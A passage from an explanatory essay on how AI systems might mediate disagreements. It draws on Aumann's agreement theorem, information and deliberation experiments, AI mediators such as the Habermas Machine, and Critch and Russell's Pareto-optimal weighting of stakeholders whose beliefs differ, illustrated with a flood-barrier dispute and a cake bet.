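$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a gap of at most 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, this comes to 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much Ana and Ben know, and two bits per message are enough. Calculating what to send is harder, and Aaronson concedes that his procedure for people with limited computing power is not yet practical.

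Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, extended the theorem to people whose priors differ. For two people, Hellman's measure of the distance between priors, which we can call $d$, amounts to the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, given what is already public. (If several pairs of priors would fit their present beliefs, the closest pair counts.) Once their probabilities for an event are common knowledge,

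$$|p_{\text{Ana}} - p_{\text{Ben}}| \le d.$$

This could help a mediator diagnose the disagreement. If Ana and Ben exchange everything honestly, reason correctly and still end up 0.3 apart, their priors must differ by at least 0.3 about something. The mediator should then ask what they assumed before they saw the evidence, such as how far to trust the consultants.

### Which conditions fail

Ana and Ben probably don't have a common prior, since they read the consultants' warnings in opposite ways. Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. Aaronson points out that whatever made two people's priors differ, perhaps their friends or kindergarten teachers, was an experience, and that they had the same prior before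 it. This gives Ben a reason to hold his prior less firmly, but it doesn't settle whether the town should build.

The other conditions can fail too. If Ben said 0.1 to show whose side he is on, his probability isn't common knowledge, because he hasn't revealed it. If Ana counts wet cellars as floods and Ben doesn't, they are forecasting different events. Either of them may also reason badly, and Aumann mentions systematic biases and people's habit of ignoring unpleasant information.

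Aaronson derives from the theory that after Ana has told Ben her estimate of 0.4, she should expect his next estimate to be 0.4 on average. Ordinary arguments are far from the theory. Few people enter one with that expectation, and the forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk barely changed their estimates.

A mediator can't identify the failed condition from the stated probabilities alone. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite series of alternating probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, unless one claims certainty and the other disagrees. For example, two people could both say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. So if Ben ignores Ana's forecast for an hour, a mediator can't conclude from the transcript that he is being unreasonable.

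And the theorem is only about probabilities. The Ben on the hill already accepts Ana's 0.4, and he votes no.

### Does correcting a belief change the policy view?

In an *information experiment*, researchers tell a random group of participants a fact that people often get wrong, then compare their beliefs and policy views with those of people who weren't told.

Americans tend to overestimate how many people in the country were born abroad. In seven experiments carried out over eleven years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019), participants who saw the true figure lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

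Haaland and Roth (2020), in *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, targeted a different belief by showing Americans research that had found no harmful effect of immigration on the labour market. Participants changed their minds about the effect, became more supportive of immigration, and were more willing to sign a petition for it. The change was still there in a later survey that the researchers disguised as a separate study, so participants were probably not just trying to please them.

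The size of the immigrant population is a current fact, while beliefs about its effect on jobs are causal. For at least some people, the causal belief seems closer to the source of the disagreement. This fits the podcast debates about AI, where the root disagreements were seldom about current facts. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, also found that it helped to tell people more than the number of immigrants. They gave Americans five statistics, some about immigrants' characteristics, and attitudes to legal immigrants improved for at least a month.

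Views on taxes show a similar contrast. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave Americans tailored information about income inequality. Participants became much more concerned about inequality, but their views on most taxes and transfers moved only slightly. The exception was the estate tax, for which support more than doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. Kuziemko and colleagues partly attribute the small effects elsewhere to low trust in government. Someone can become convinced that inequality is a serious problem and still oppose higher taxes because they think the government would waste the money.

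People may also accept a correction but keep the political views that went with the error. During the 2017 French presidential election, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues showed voters misleading statements by Marine Le Pen, with or without the official figures (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2020). The figures corrected voters' beliefs but did not reduce their support for her. Voters who saw only the official figures on immigration became more supportive of her, apparently because the figures drew their attention to immigration.

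A person's beliefs can change a lot without changing their policy view, so an unchanged policy view doesn't show that the disagreement was about values. Ana, for example, votes for the barrier as long as she puts the chance of a flood above 0.2. If a correction lowers her estimate from 0.4 to 0.25, she still votes yes. Researchers would learn more by asking how much she would pay for the barrier, an amount that falls from 20 to 12.5.

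### Does deliberation change both?

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling, which gives people much more than a single fact. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting, often over a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. Then they take the survey again.

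In 2019 an American event called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters to discuss five issues, while a control group only took surveys. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report that Democrats and Republicans moved much closer together on policy and disliked each other less. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

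*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants still voted differently from the control group a year later, and attributes this to greater political engagement. That is an impressive effect for one weekend, but it doesn't show that the two parties' policy views stayed close together.

The weekend also combines so many elements that we can't tell which of them changed participants' policy views. Participants learn facts during those few days, but the facts may not have caused the change. Participants may instead have come to care about different things after meeting people whom a policy would affect.

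*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed earlier deliberative polls to test whether participants came to rank the options along a shared scale. With flood defences, such a scale might run from doing nothing to building a high wall, with each resident liking a plan less the further it is from their favourite. Deliberation brought people's rankings closer to this pattern but did not generally increase agreement about which option was best. It may have made clearer to people what they disagreed on, which a mediator would also want to know.

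### AI systems that draft common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. People in the UK, in groups of about five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these, criticised the winner in writing, and then ranked a set of revised statements.

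Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with brief training and a bonus for winning, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. Groups also became less divided, with the majority's lead over the minority growing by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. There was no such change when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

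These shifts may not last. Participants gave their positions immediately before and after a session of about an hour, and the published comparison includes no later measurement. We also don't know why people changed their positions. They might have learned a fact from the joint statement, wanted to side with the group, or found the wording fair. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that a human mediator won, which suggests that a good joint statement can shift opinion whoever writes it.

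The machine does not check facts, and its creators acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions and did not move on Brexit.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Another team's simulations cast some doubt on this. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a version of the method built on a smaller model did no better choosing among 50 drafts than writing only one. That test scored statements by the probability a language model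 assigned them given each person's opinion, which may be a poor guide to what people would endorse.

Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them, including Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation depends on. Tessler and colleagues respond to the worry about consensus by saying that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of where they still differ.

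In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate for their users, because most people don't have time for the reading and writing involved. The representatives therefore need to disagree as their users would. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave language-model agents the starting answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle. In the fairest comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and consensus did not indicate that their answer was right.

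Like the rest of this line of research, *Beyond Majority*, a 2026 MIT thesis, starts from the complaint that averages and vote counts discard the reasons why people disagree. Its system rewrites a policy proposal to gain support across groups while keeping its intent, and uses language models with survey-based profiles to predict how each group would react. The chosen rewrite raised simulated agreement, but the simulation matched real opinion poorly. In a separate survey of real people, 58.1 per cent agreed with a rewritten proposal, but nobody was asked about the original version at the same time, so the figure doesn't show that rewriting helped.

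### AI systems that correct a belief

Another kind of system tries to change a belief rather than find wording that suits everyone. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

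Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 people and removed possible causes one at a time. In the first study, the standard dialogue reduced belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the second, it reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
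|---|---|
| Nothing (first study) | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences as large as six or seven points, so tone and framing may still matter a little. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. The dialogues also worked on people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory. That is encouraging if Ben's neighbours all doubt the flood, but Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the chat and did not ask about policy.

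In these dialogues, the AI makes a simple diagnosis by asking why someone holds a belief, and then addresses that reason. But every version of the treatment that used evidence aimed it at the participant's own reasons. No group received good evidence about someone else's reasons, so we can't tell how much the tailoring contributed.

The method also depends on knowing who is wrong. Researchers can tell an AI to argue against a conspiracy theory because the evidence already contradicts it. If the system told Ben that the chance of a flood was 0.4, it would be taking Ana's side in an open question, and if she were wrong, its ability to change people's minds would help spread her error.

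### Has anyone compared drafting with diagnosis?

No published experiment seems to have given some groups a mediator that drafts a joint statement and others a mediator that identifies the belief they differ on and gets it checked. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), for example, describes an experiment in which sellers in a dispute with a buyer had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. It compares who mediates, not what the mediator tries to find out.

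A simpler tool can also work better than an interactive system in some ways. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports a trial in which 267 people used either an AI coach based on negotiation theory, a general chatbot, or a plain handbook. The coach reduced fear more than the chatbot did, but people with the handbook felt more capable than either AI group and found their material easier to use. In interviews, participants said they wanted an overview before detailed advice, but the coach had given them the advice one turn at a time.

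To test whether diagnosis helps, a trial would need to compare at least three kinds of mediation among people who disagree about a real local decision. One mediator would draft a statement. Another would find the source of the disagreement and provide evidence on it. The third would provide evidence of equal quality on a randomly chosen premise of the dispute, to check whether evidence alone explains any benefit. Researchers would record participants' forecasts, votes and willingness to pay, and measure them again some months later. If diagnosis helps, the second mediator should do better than the third when people differ in their beliefs, but have little advantage when they differ in their values.

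### What a diagnosing mediator would do with Ana and Ben

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but it puts together what the theory and the experiments suggest.

1. The mediator asks Ana and Ben separately for their votes, forecasts and reasons, so that neither is performing for the other. It then shows them both a one-page map of the dispute, with their permission, before asking anything more detailed.
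2. It checks that they mean the same thing by a flood. If Ana is counting wet cellars, it asks both of them for a new forecast of water on the ground floor.
3. It asks Ben how he would vote if the chance of a flood were 0.4, and Ana how she would vote if it were 0.1. Suppose both would switch. Their forecasts are then the likely source.
4. It asks what each forecast rests on. The answer is the old embankment, which Ana thinks is probably leaking and Ben thinks is probably sound. Both say that an inspection would change their forecast.
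5. Before anyone inspects the embankment, Ana and Ben choose an engineer they both trust and write down how they would vote after each result. Since people tend to judge experts by whether they like their conclusions, they should choose before they know the conclusion.
6. The engineer reports, and the mediator asks for their forecasts and votes again. If the embankment leaks, both put the chance of a flood at 0.5, so the barrier is worth 25 to each of them and both vote yes. If it is sound, both put the chance at 0 and vote no.

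Ben may go back on what he wrote. If the engineer finds a leak and Ben still votes no, the mediator learns that the embankment was not the only source of the disagreement, and it can ask about the levy or his field.

A drafting mediator might have offered them a statement that the town should protect homes at a price residents can afford. Both could endorse it, and the embankment would stay unexamined. (A good drafter might propose an inspection too, but only if someone had mentioned the embankment.)

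The Ben on the hill would still vote no at step 3, but an inspection might help. If he and Ana both think there is a 0.2 chance that the embankment is sound, there is the same chance that the engineer's report will persuade Ana to agree with him. If the embankment leaks, the barrier is worth 25 to her and 6.25 to him, and more evidence of the same kind won't make them agree.

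## What compromise can a system find while beliefs still differ?

A disagreement about the facts can continue after mediation. The embankment may be impossible to inspect, or Ana and Ben may hear all of each other's evidence and keep their forecasts. A system that acts for both of them then needs a plan they can both accept while still disagreeing about the river.

Economists look for plans that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no change would suit one stakeholder better without suiting another worse. This is a weak requirement, because a machine can meet it by serving one person and ignoring the other, as any concession would suit the favoured person less (Critch, 2017, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*). But a plan that doesn't meet it misses an improvement that nobody would have objected to.

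### When everyone shares a forecast

Harsanyi's theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), applies when people share the same beliefs. In the version that Mongin (1994) gives, everyone maximises expected utility, and a planner who is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are must have a utility function $u$ that is a weighted sum of theirs:

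$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

The weights $a_i$ measure how much each person counts, and the constant $b$ makes no difference to any choice.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply this to a machine that serves several people. The machine follows a *decision rule*, which specifies what it will do after anything it might observe. If the stakeholders share the same beliefs, a decision rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$ for some fixed weights. (None of the weights is negative. If one of them is zero, the rule must also break ties in that stakeholder's favour.)

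The Ben on the hill accepts Ana's forecast of 0.4, so the theorem applies to them. Building the barrier leaves Ana 10 better off and Ben 5 worse off, so the system should build it if Ana's weight is more than one third. If a survey then raises their shared forecast to 0.6, Ana gains 20 and Ben loses 2.5, so the system should build it if Ana's weight is more than one ninth. The survey changes what each stands to gain or lose, but their weights stay as they were when they set up the system.

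### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to show why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they have not yet seen. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. Each knows what the other believes.

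If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this to splitting, although they know one of them will get nothing.

No fixed weights produce this rule. Suppose the robot weights Alice's utility by $r$ and Bob's by $1-r$. Once it sees the cake, it scores giving Alice everything at $30r$, splitting at 20, and giving Bob everything at $30(1-r)$. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour.

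| Rule | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, $r$ below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed weights, $r$ between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weights, $r$ above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| The bet | Gives it to whoever guessed the colour | 27 | 27 |

At exactly two thirds, giving Alice the whole cake ties with splitting it, so the robot could choose by colour, giving her the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green. But Bob would then expect only 18, and he still would not get the whole cake, whatever its colour.

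### How the weights move

Fixed weights do work if the robot applies them before it sees anything. Imagine plotting every possible decision rule as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each worked out from that person's own beliefs. The robot can also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two rules, so the points fill a shape without dents. Any Pareto-optimal rule lies on the outer edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. So the rule maximises

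$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B],$$

where $E_A$ is an expectation according to Alice's beliefs and $E_B$ one according to Bob's.

Each expectation is an average over what the robot might observe. If we write $o$ for an observation and $a_o$ for what the robot does after it, the sum becomes

$$\sum_o \Big( w_A P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A \mid o, a_o] + w_B P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B \mid o, a_o] \Big).$$

The robot can choose a different action for each observation, so it can maximise each bracket separately. After seeing $o$, it should therefore multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to $o$, using $w_A P_A(o)$ for Alice and $w_B P_B(o)$ for Bob.

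Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which are 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to one. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's scores swap and Bob gets it.

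A smaller disagreement would not lead to a bet. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, a red cake would shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split it. Both would prefer this, because a 60 per cent chance of a whole cake is worth only 18 to each of them, less than a guaranteed half.

The same reasoning works for a long series of observations and actions. Critch and Russell's theorem says that a decision rule is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights $w_j$, it always chooses an action $a$ that maximises

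$$\sum_j w_j\;P_j(o_1,\dots,o_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\;E_j[U_j \mid h_i, a].$$

Here $h_i$ is everything the system has seen and done so far. The system judges each action's value to a stakeholder by that stakeholder's own beliefs, and gives more weight to stakeholders whose beliefs better predicted its observations. If all the stakeholders share the same beliefs, they always assign the same probabilities to the observations, so the weights keep their proportions and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

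Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of hypotheses in the same way. Critch notes that the machine acts as if it were testing two hypotheses. One is that Alice is right about the world and her values are the correct ones to pursue, and the other is that Bob is right and his values are the correct ones. He calls this link between facts and values a fiction, since the cake being red is no evidence that Alice deserves it. The weights shift only because Alice and Bob would both have agreed to that beforehand.

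### Talking comes first

The theorem assumes that the stakeholders have common knowledge of the decision rule and of one another's priors. Critch and Russell use "priors" to mean what people believe when the system starts work, after they have heard each other's views and decided not to revise their own further. Aumann's theorem implies that Alice and Bob can still have different forecasts at this point only if they started from different assumptions. Critch and Russell add that it is enough for the disagreement to have persisted in a way the system cannot mediate.

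Without this assumption, the robot might arrange a foolish bet. If Bob has been to the bakery, Alice should find out what he saw before she risks her half of the cake. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information. Each of them could say how their forecast would depend on the other's, and the robot could look for a pair of forecasts consistent with both answers. But there may be several such pairs, and Critch leaves open how to choose one.

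### An agreement about a river gauge

If Ben doubts the flood, he and Ana could make a similar deal. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a gauge at the bridge will pass three metres next winter, while Ben puts the chance at 0.2. They agree that the town will build the barrier if the gauge passes that level and won't otherwise, so Ana expects the town to build it and Ben doesn't.

How good the deal is depends on how they think the reading would change their forecasts. In one version, both would put the chance of a flood at 0.5 after a high reading and at 0 after a low one. In another, they think a single winter's reading can't help predict the next twenty years, so neither would change their forecast. The table shows what each person expects to lose from the cost of the barrier and the risk of a flood, assuming that waiting for the reading costs nothing. The last column is for the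 Ben on the hill, who shares all of Ana's forecasts, including the one for the gauge.

| Plan | Ana | Ben who doubts the flood | Ben on the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never build | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Use the gauge, if the reading changes both forecasts | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Use the gauge, if the reading changes neither | 12 | 6 | 9 |

If the reading changes both forecasts, Ana and the doubting Ben each prefer the deal to getting their own way. Ana saves the cost of the barrier if it turns out to be unnecessary, and Ben gets a barrier if he turns out to need one. They will also want the same thing once they have the reading, so the weights hardly matter.

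If the reading changes neither forecast, the deal is a pure bet, like the one on the cake. Building still gains Ana 10 and loses Ben 5, whatever the reading. With equal fixed weights, the system would build after either reading. With shifting weights, it scores building at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 after a high reading and at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 after a low one, so it builds only after a high one. Both prefer this to tossing a coin.

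The Ben on the hill would do better with the coin toss. He agrees with Ana that the gauge will probably pass three metres, so to him the deal is mostly a promise to build. If a system offered the deal without first finding out which Ben it was dealing with, it might treat the deal as a fair compromise when he would see himself as losing.

Critch and Russell expect contracts between people with different beliefs to settle bets of this kind implicitly. They suggest that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed. For example, the rival AI teams in the 2020 research agenda could merge and use the result of a named test to decide which team gets more say.

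### A test on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a simple system that follows the theorem. The system moves around a grid representing a frozen lake, on behalf of two imaginary stakeholders. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes one move in five go wrong.

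In one trial, every move worked as intended. The system set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it headed for goal 1 instead. The first stakeholder had given eight successes in a row a probability of 1, and the second had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the second stakeholder's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its original size. In another trial, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first stakeholder had considered that impossible, so their weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

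Desai and colleagues also checked how the losing stakeholder would rate the deal while the system was running. From each position along the route, they ran 100 simulations in which that stakeholder's beliefs were true. In the first trial, the second stakeholder would have stayed optimistic until the system turned, when their expected reward would have dropped sharply.

The experiment confirms that the calculation can run and that the system settles bets as the theorem predicts. But the researchers wrote the stakeholders' beliefs and goals into the program. Real stakeholders might not describe their beliefs accurately, and might try to leave once they saw they were losing.

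### Will the loser keep to the deal?

Once Bob sees a red cake, he gets nothing under the agreement but would get 20 by going back to an even split. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a deal like this depends on whether people will honour it after the bets are settled. If the losers can take back control of the system, the winners may never get their share, and people who foresee this have little reason to sign.

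One answer is to choose a trigger that both sides regard as good evidence on the question they disagree about. In the version of the gauge deal where a high reading changes Ben's forecast, he already wants the barrier when the town has to build it. In the version where the reading doesn't change his forecast, he would rather back out, because building costs him 10 and not building has an expected cost of 5. That version is a pure bet, so the town would need a way to hold him to it, such as collecting the money for the barrier before the winter.

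Critch identifies a related gap in the theorem, which doesn't account for what people could get by walking away. The starting weights have to leave each side better off than it would be without an agreement. To keep people from leaving later, a system could also stop reducing a stakeholder's weight at the point where they would do better on their own. This would give up some of the gains the stakeholders expected from betting, but may be necessary if nobody can enforce the original terms.

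Some people might also refuse such a deal because it seems unfair. In NeurIPS's reviews of the paper (2018), one referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours someone else. A supporter of the theorem can reply that a dislike of unequal outcomes belongs in the utility function. Alice might feel so bad about leaving Bob with nothing that a whole cake would be worth only 22 to her. The bet would then be worth 19.8, and she would rather split. But the system would have to learn how each person feels about what others get, as well as about their own share.

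### Who gains by lying?

The theorem assumes that everyone's beliefs are known. A real system would have to ask people what they believe, and Alice can do better by lying. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob honestly reports a 10 per cent chance that the cake is red. Alice believes the chance is 90 per cent but reports 50. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, which is just high enough that the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 18, which is less than the 20 he would get from always splitting.

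Bob can use the same trick. The table gives Alice's expected utility first and Bob's second.

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50 per cent | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each of them gains by reporting 50 per cent, whatever the other does. If they both do it, the robot splits the cake and they lose the benefit of the bet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating is still a problem in this example, although another of the NeurIPS referees thought that the method removes it by rewarding people for predicting accurately. If Alice understates her confidence, she loses nothing if she is right and saves half a cake if she is wrong.

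Critch notes that people might also be tempted to exaggerate what they could get without an agreement, so that the other side offers them more weight, or to misstate their beliefs so that the machine's decisions seem to matter more to them than they do.

It is hard to design a rule that avoids all this. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, study rules that use people's reported beliefs and values to choose a plan for what will happen in each possible state of the world. They prove that if nobody can gain by lying, and the chosen plan is always Pareto-optimal by people's own beliefs, the rule must be a dictatorship that always picks the same person's favourite plan. Their framework covers public decisions in which nobody can pay anyone else.

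A rule can still share power and give people no reason to lie if it gives up some efficiency. In one of Bahel and Sprumont's examples, two councillors use a horse race to decide who chooses the site for an airport. The first chooses if horse 1 wins and the second if horse 2 wins, but they swap horses if each thinks the other's horse will win. A robot could similarly let Alice decide what happens to a red cake and Bob what happens to a green one. Each would take the whole cake, both would expect 27, and neither would gain by lying. But if both thought that red was 60 per cent likely, Alice would expect 18 and Bob 12 under this rule, while splitting the cake would give each of them 20.

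Payments might help. The 2020 agenda suggests learning from *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions*, in which honest bidders do not regret their bids. Each bidder pays the amount that the others lose because of their bid. Without Alice, Bob would get the whole cake, worth 30. If Alice reports honestly, he expects 27, so she pays 3 and is left with 24. If she reports 50 per cent, he expects 18, so she pays 12 and is left with 17. Lying no longer helps her, and the honest bet is still better than splitting the cake. But Alice and Bob need something to pay with that they value at a known rate in cake, and the payments have to go to a third party. Residents may also object to paying for influence over a public decision.

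The agenda also suggests letting people report privately to the system, because they may fear upsetting each other or being exploited if they reveal that they are confused. It mentions *differential privacy*, a set of techniques that limit what outsiders can learn about any one person from a system's output. Privacy might make people more candid, but it would not remove Alice's reason to lie. She does better by reporting 50 per cent than by being honest whether Bob reports a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of red, so she doesn't need to see his report to benefit from lying. Private reports also conflict with the assumption that stakeholders know each other's beliefs. If Bob tells only the system what he saw at the bakery, Alice may make a bet she would have refused had she known.

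Two of the referees pointed out that many people could not give the system exact probabilities. Suppose Ben can say only that the chance of a high reading is between 0.1 and 0.4. If he and Ana start with equal weights, a high reading would leave her with between 67 and 89 per cent of the total weight. A written agreement about the gauge avoids this problem, because Ben only has to decide whether he would sign it.

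### Beliefs that nobody checks

Weights change only when the system observes something that the stakeholders predicted differently. If Ana and Ben both think there is a 0.5 chance of a wet winter, then a wet winter doesn't change their weights, however much they disagree about floods. Some predictions can never be checked. If the town replaces the old embankment with the barrier, nobody will learn whether the embankment would have held. Forecasts about the year 2100 can be checked, but too late to influence any decision that depends on them. In these cases, the system keeps its current weights and continues to judge each plan by each person's own beliefs, so the stakeholders return to ordinary bargaining.

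They can bet on something that happens sooner, as Ana and Ben do with the gauge. But Ana could be right about next winter, wrong about the flood, and still get her barrier. Under the theorem, the observation they bet on need not be relevant to the decision, as in the example of the cake's colour.

### Influence follows accuracy

Over a long period, small differences in accuracy can transfer nearly all the influence to one person. Suppose the system also records the weather, and each day Ana puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and Ben puts it at 0.5. In a year with 219 wet days out of 365, Ana's weight grows relative to Ben's by a factor of

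$$1.2^{219} \times 0.8^{146} \approx 1{,}500.$$

If they started with equal weight, Ben now has less than a thousandth of the total. He has lost almost all his say over the barrier because he was slightly wrong about rain.

A similar process may happen in financial markets, where people who forecast better tend to win money from people who forecast worse. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace this idea through several decades of economics, including the hope that good forecasters would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to the truth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine whose share shrinks to nothing in the long run. The result can fail in markets where people cannot trade on every uncertainty.

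More accurate prices might benefit everyone who uses a market, but it is less clear why a good forecaster's values should count for more in a town's decisions. A developer with better data than the residents could gradually gain control of a shared system, whatever the developer's goals.

Stakeholders can protect their weight by giving some probability to each other's beliefs being right. If Ben gives a 0.1 chance to Ana's whole account of the weather being right, the probability he gives to any sequence of wet and dry days is at least a tenth of hers. If they start with equal weights, his weight can therefore never fall below a tenth of hers. The stakeholder on the frozen lake lacked this protection because they thought a slip was impossible.

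They can also agree in advance that only a few named observations will count, or set a minimum for each person's weight. Either rule makes them worse off by their own forecasts, because it prevents bets that each expects to win. But those forecasts contradict each other, so the bets may not be worth protecting. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) uses a welfare criterion designed for people with different beliefs, and describes circumstances in which limits on borrowing and trading are desirable.

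## Should a system honour an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs?

Alice and Bob agreed to bet the cake because each thought the other was wrong about its colour. A system that acts for them could carry out the agreement, as the rule with shifting weights does. A case with higher stakes makes it easier to see what might be wrong with that.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who gives himself a probability $p$ of winning therefore wants to fight if $p - 5(1-p) > 0$, that is, if $p > 5/6$. Both men are 85 per cent sure of winning, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and wants to fight. If they thought the odds were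 even, each would expect −2 and neither would want to fight.

The two men's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.7, so they can't both be right. Whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, so the pair ends up 4 worse off (if we can add their utilities together). A system instructed to do whatever both men prefer would still help them duel, because both want to.

The men disagree about both who will win and who should win, and the two disagreements cancel out. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* in a paper written in 1997 (Mongin, 2015, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*). His own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life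 and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organisation has offered to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees to it, and both groups agree.

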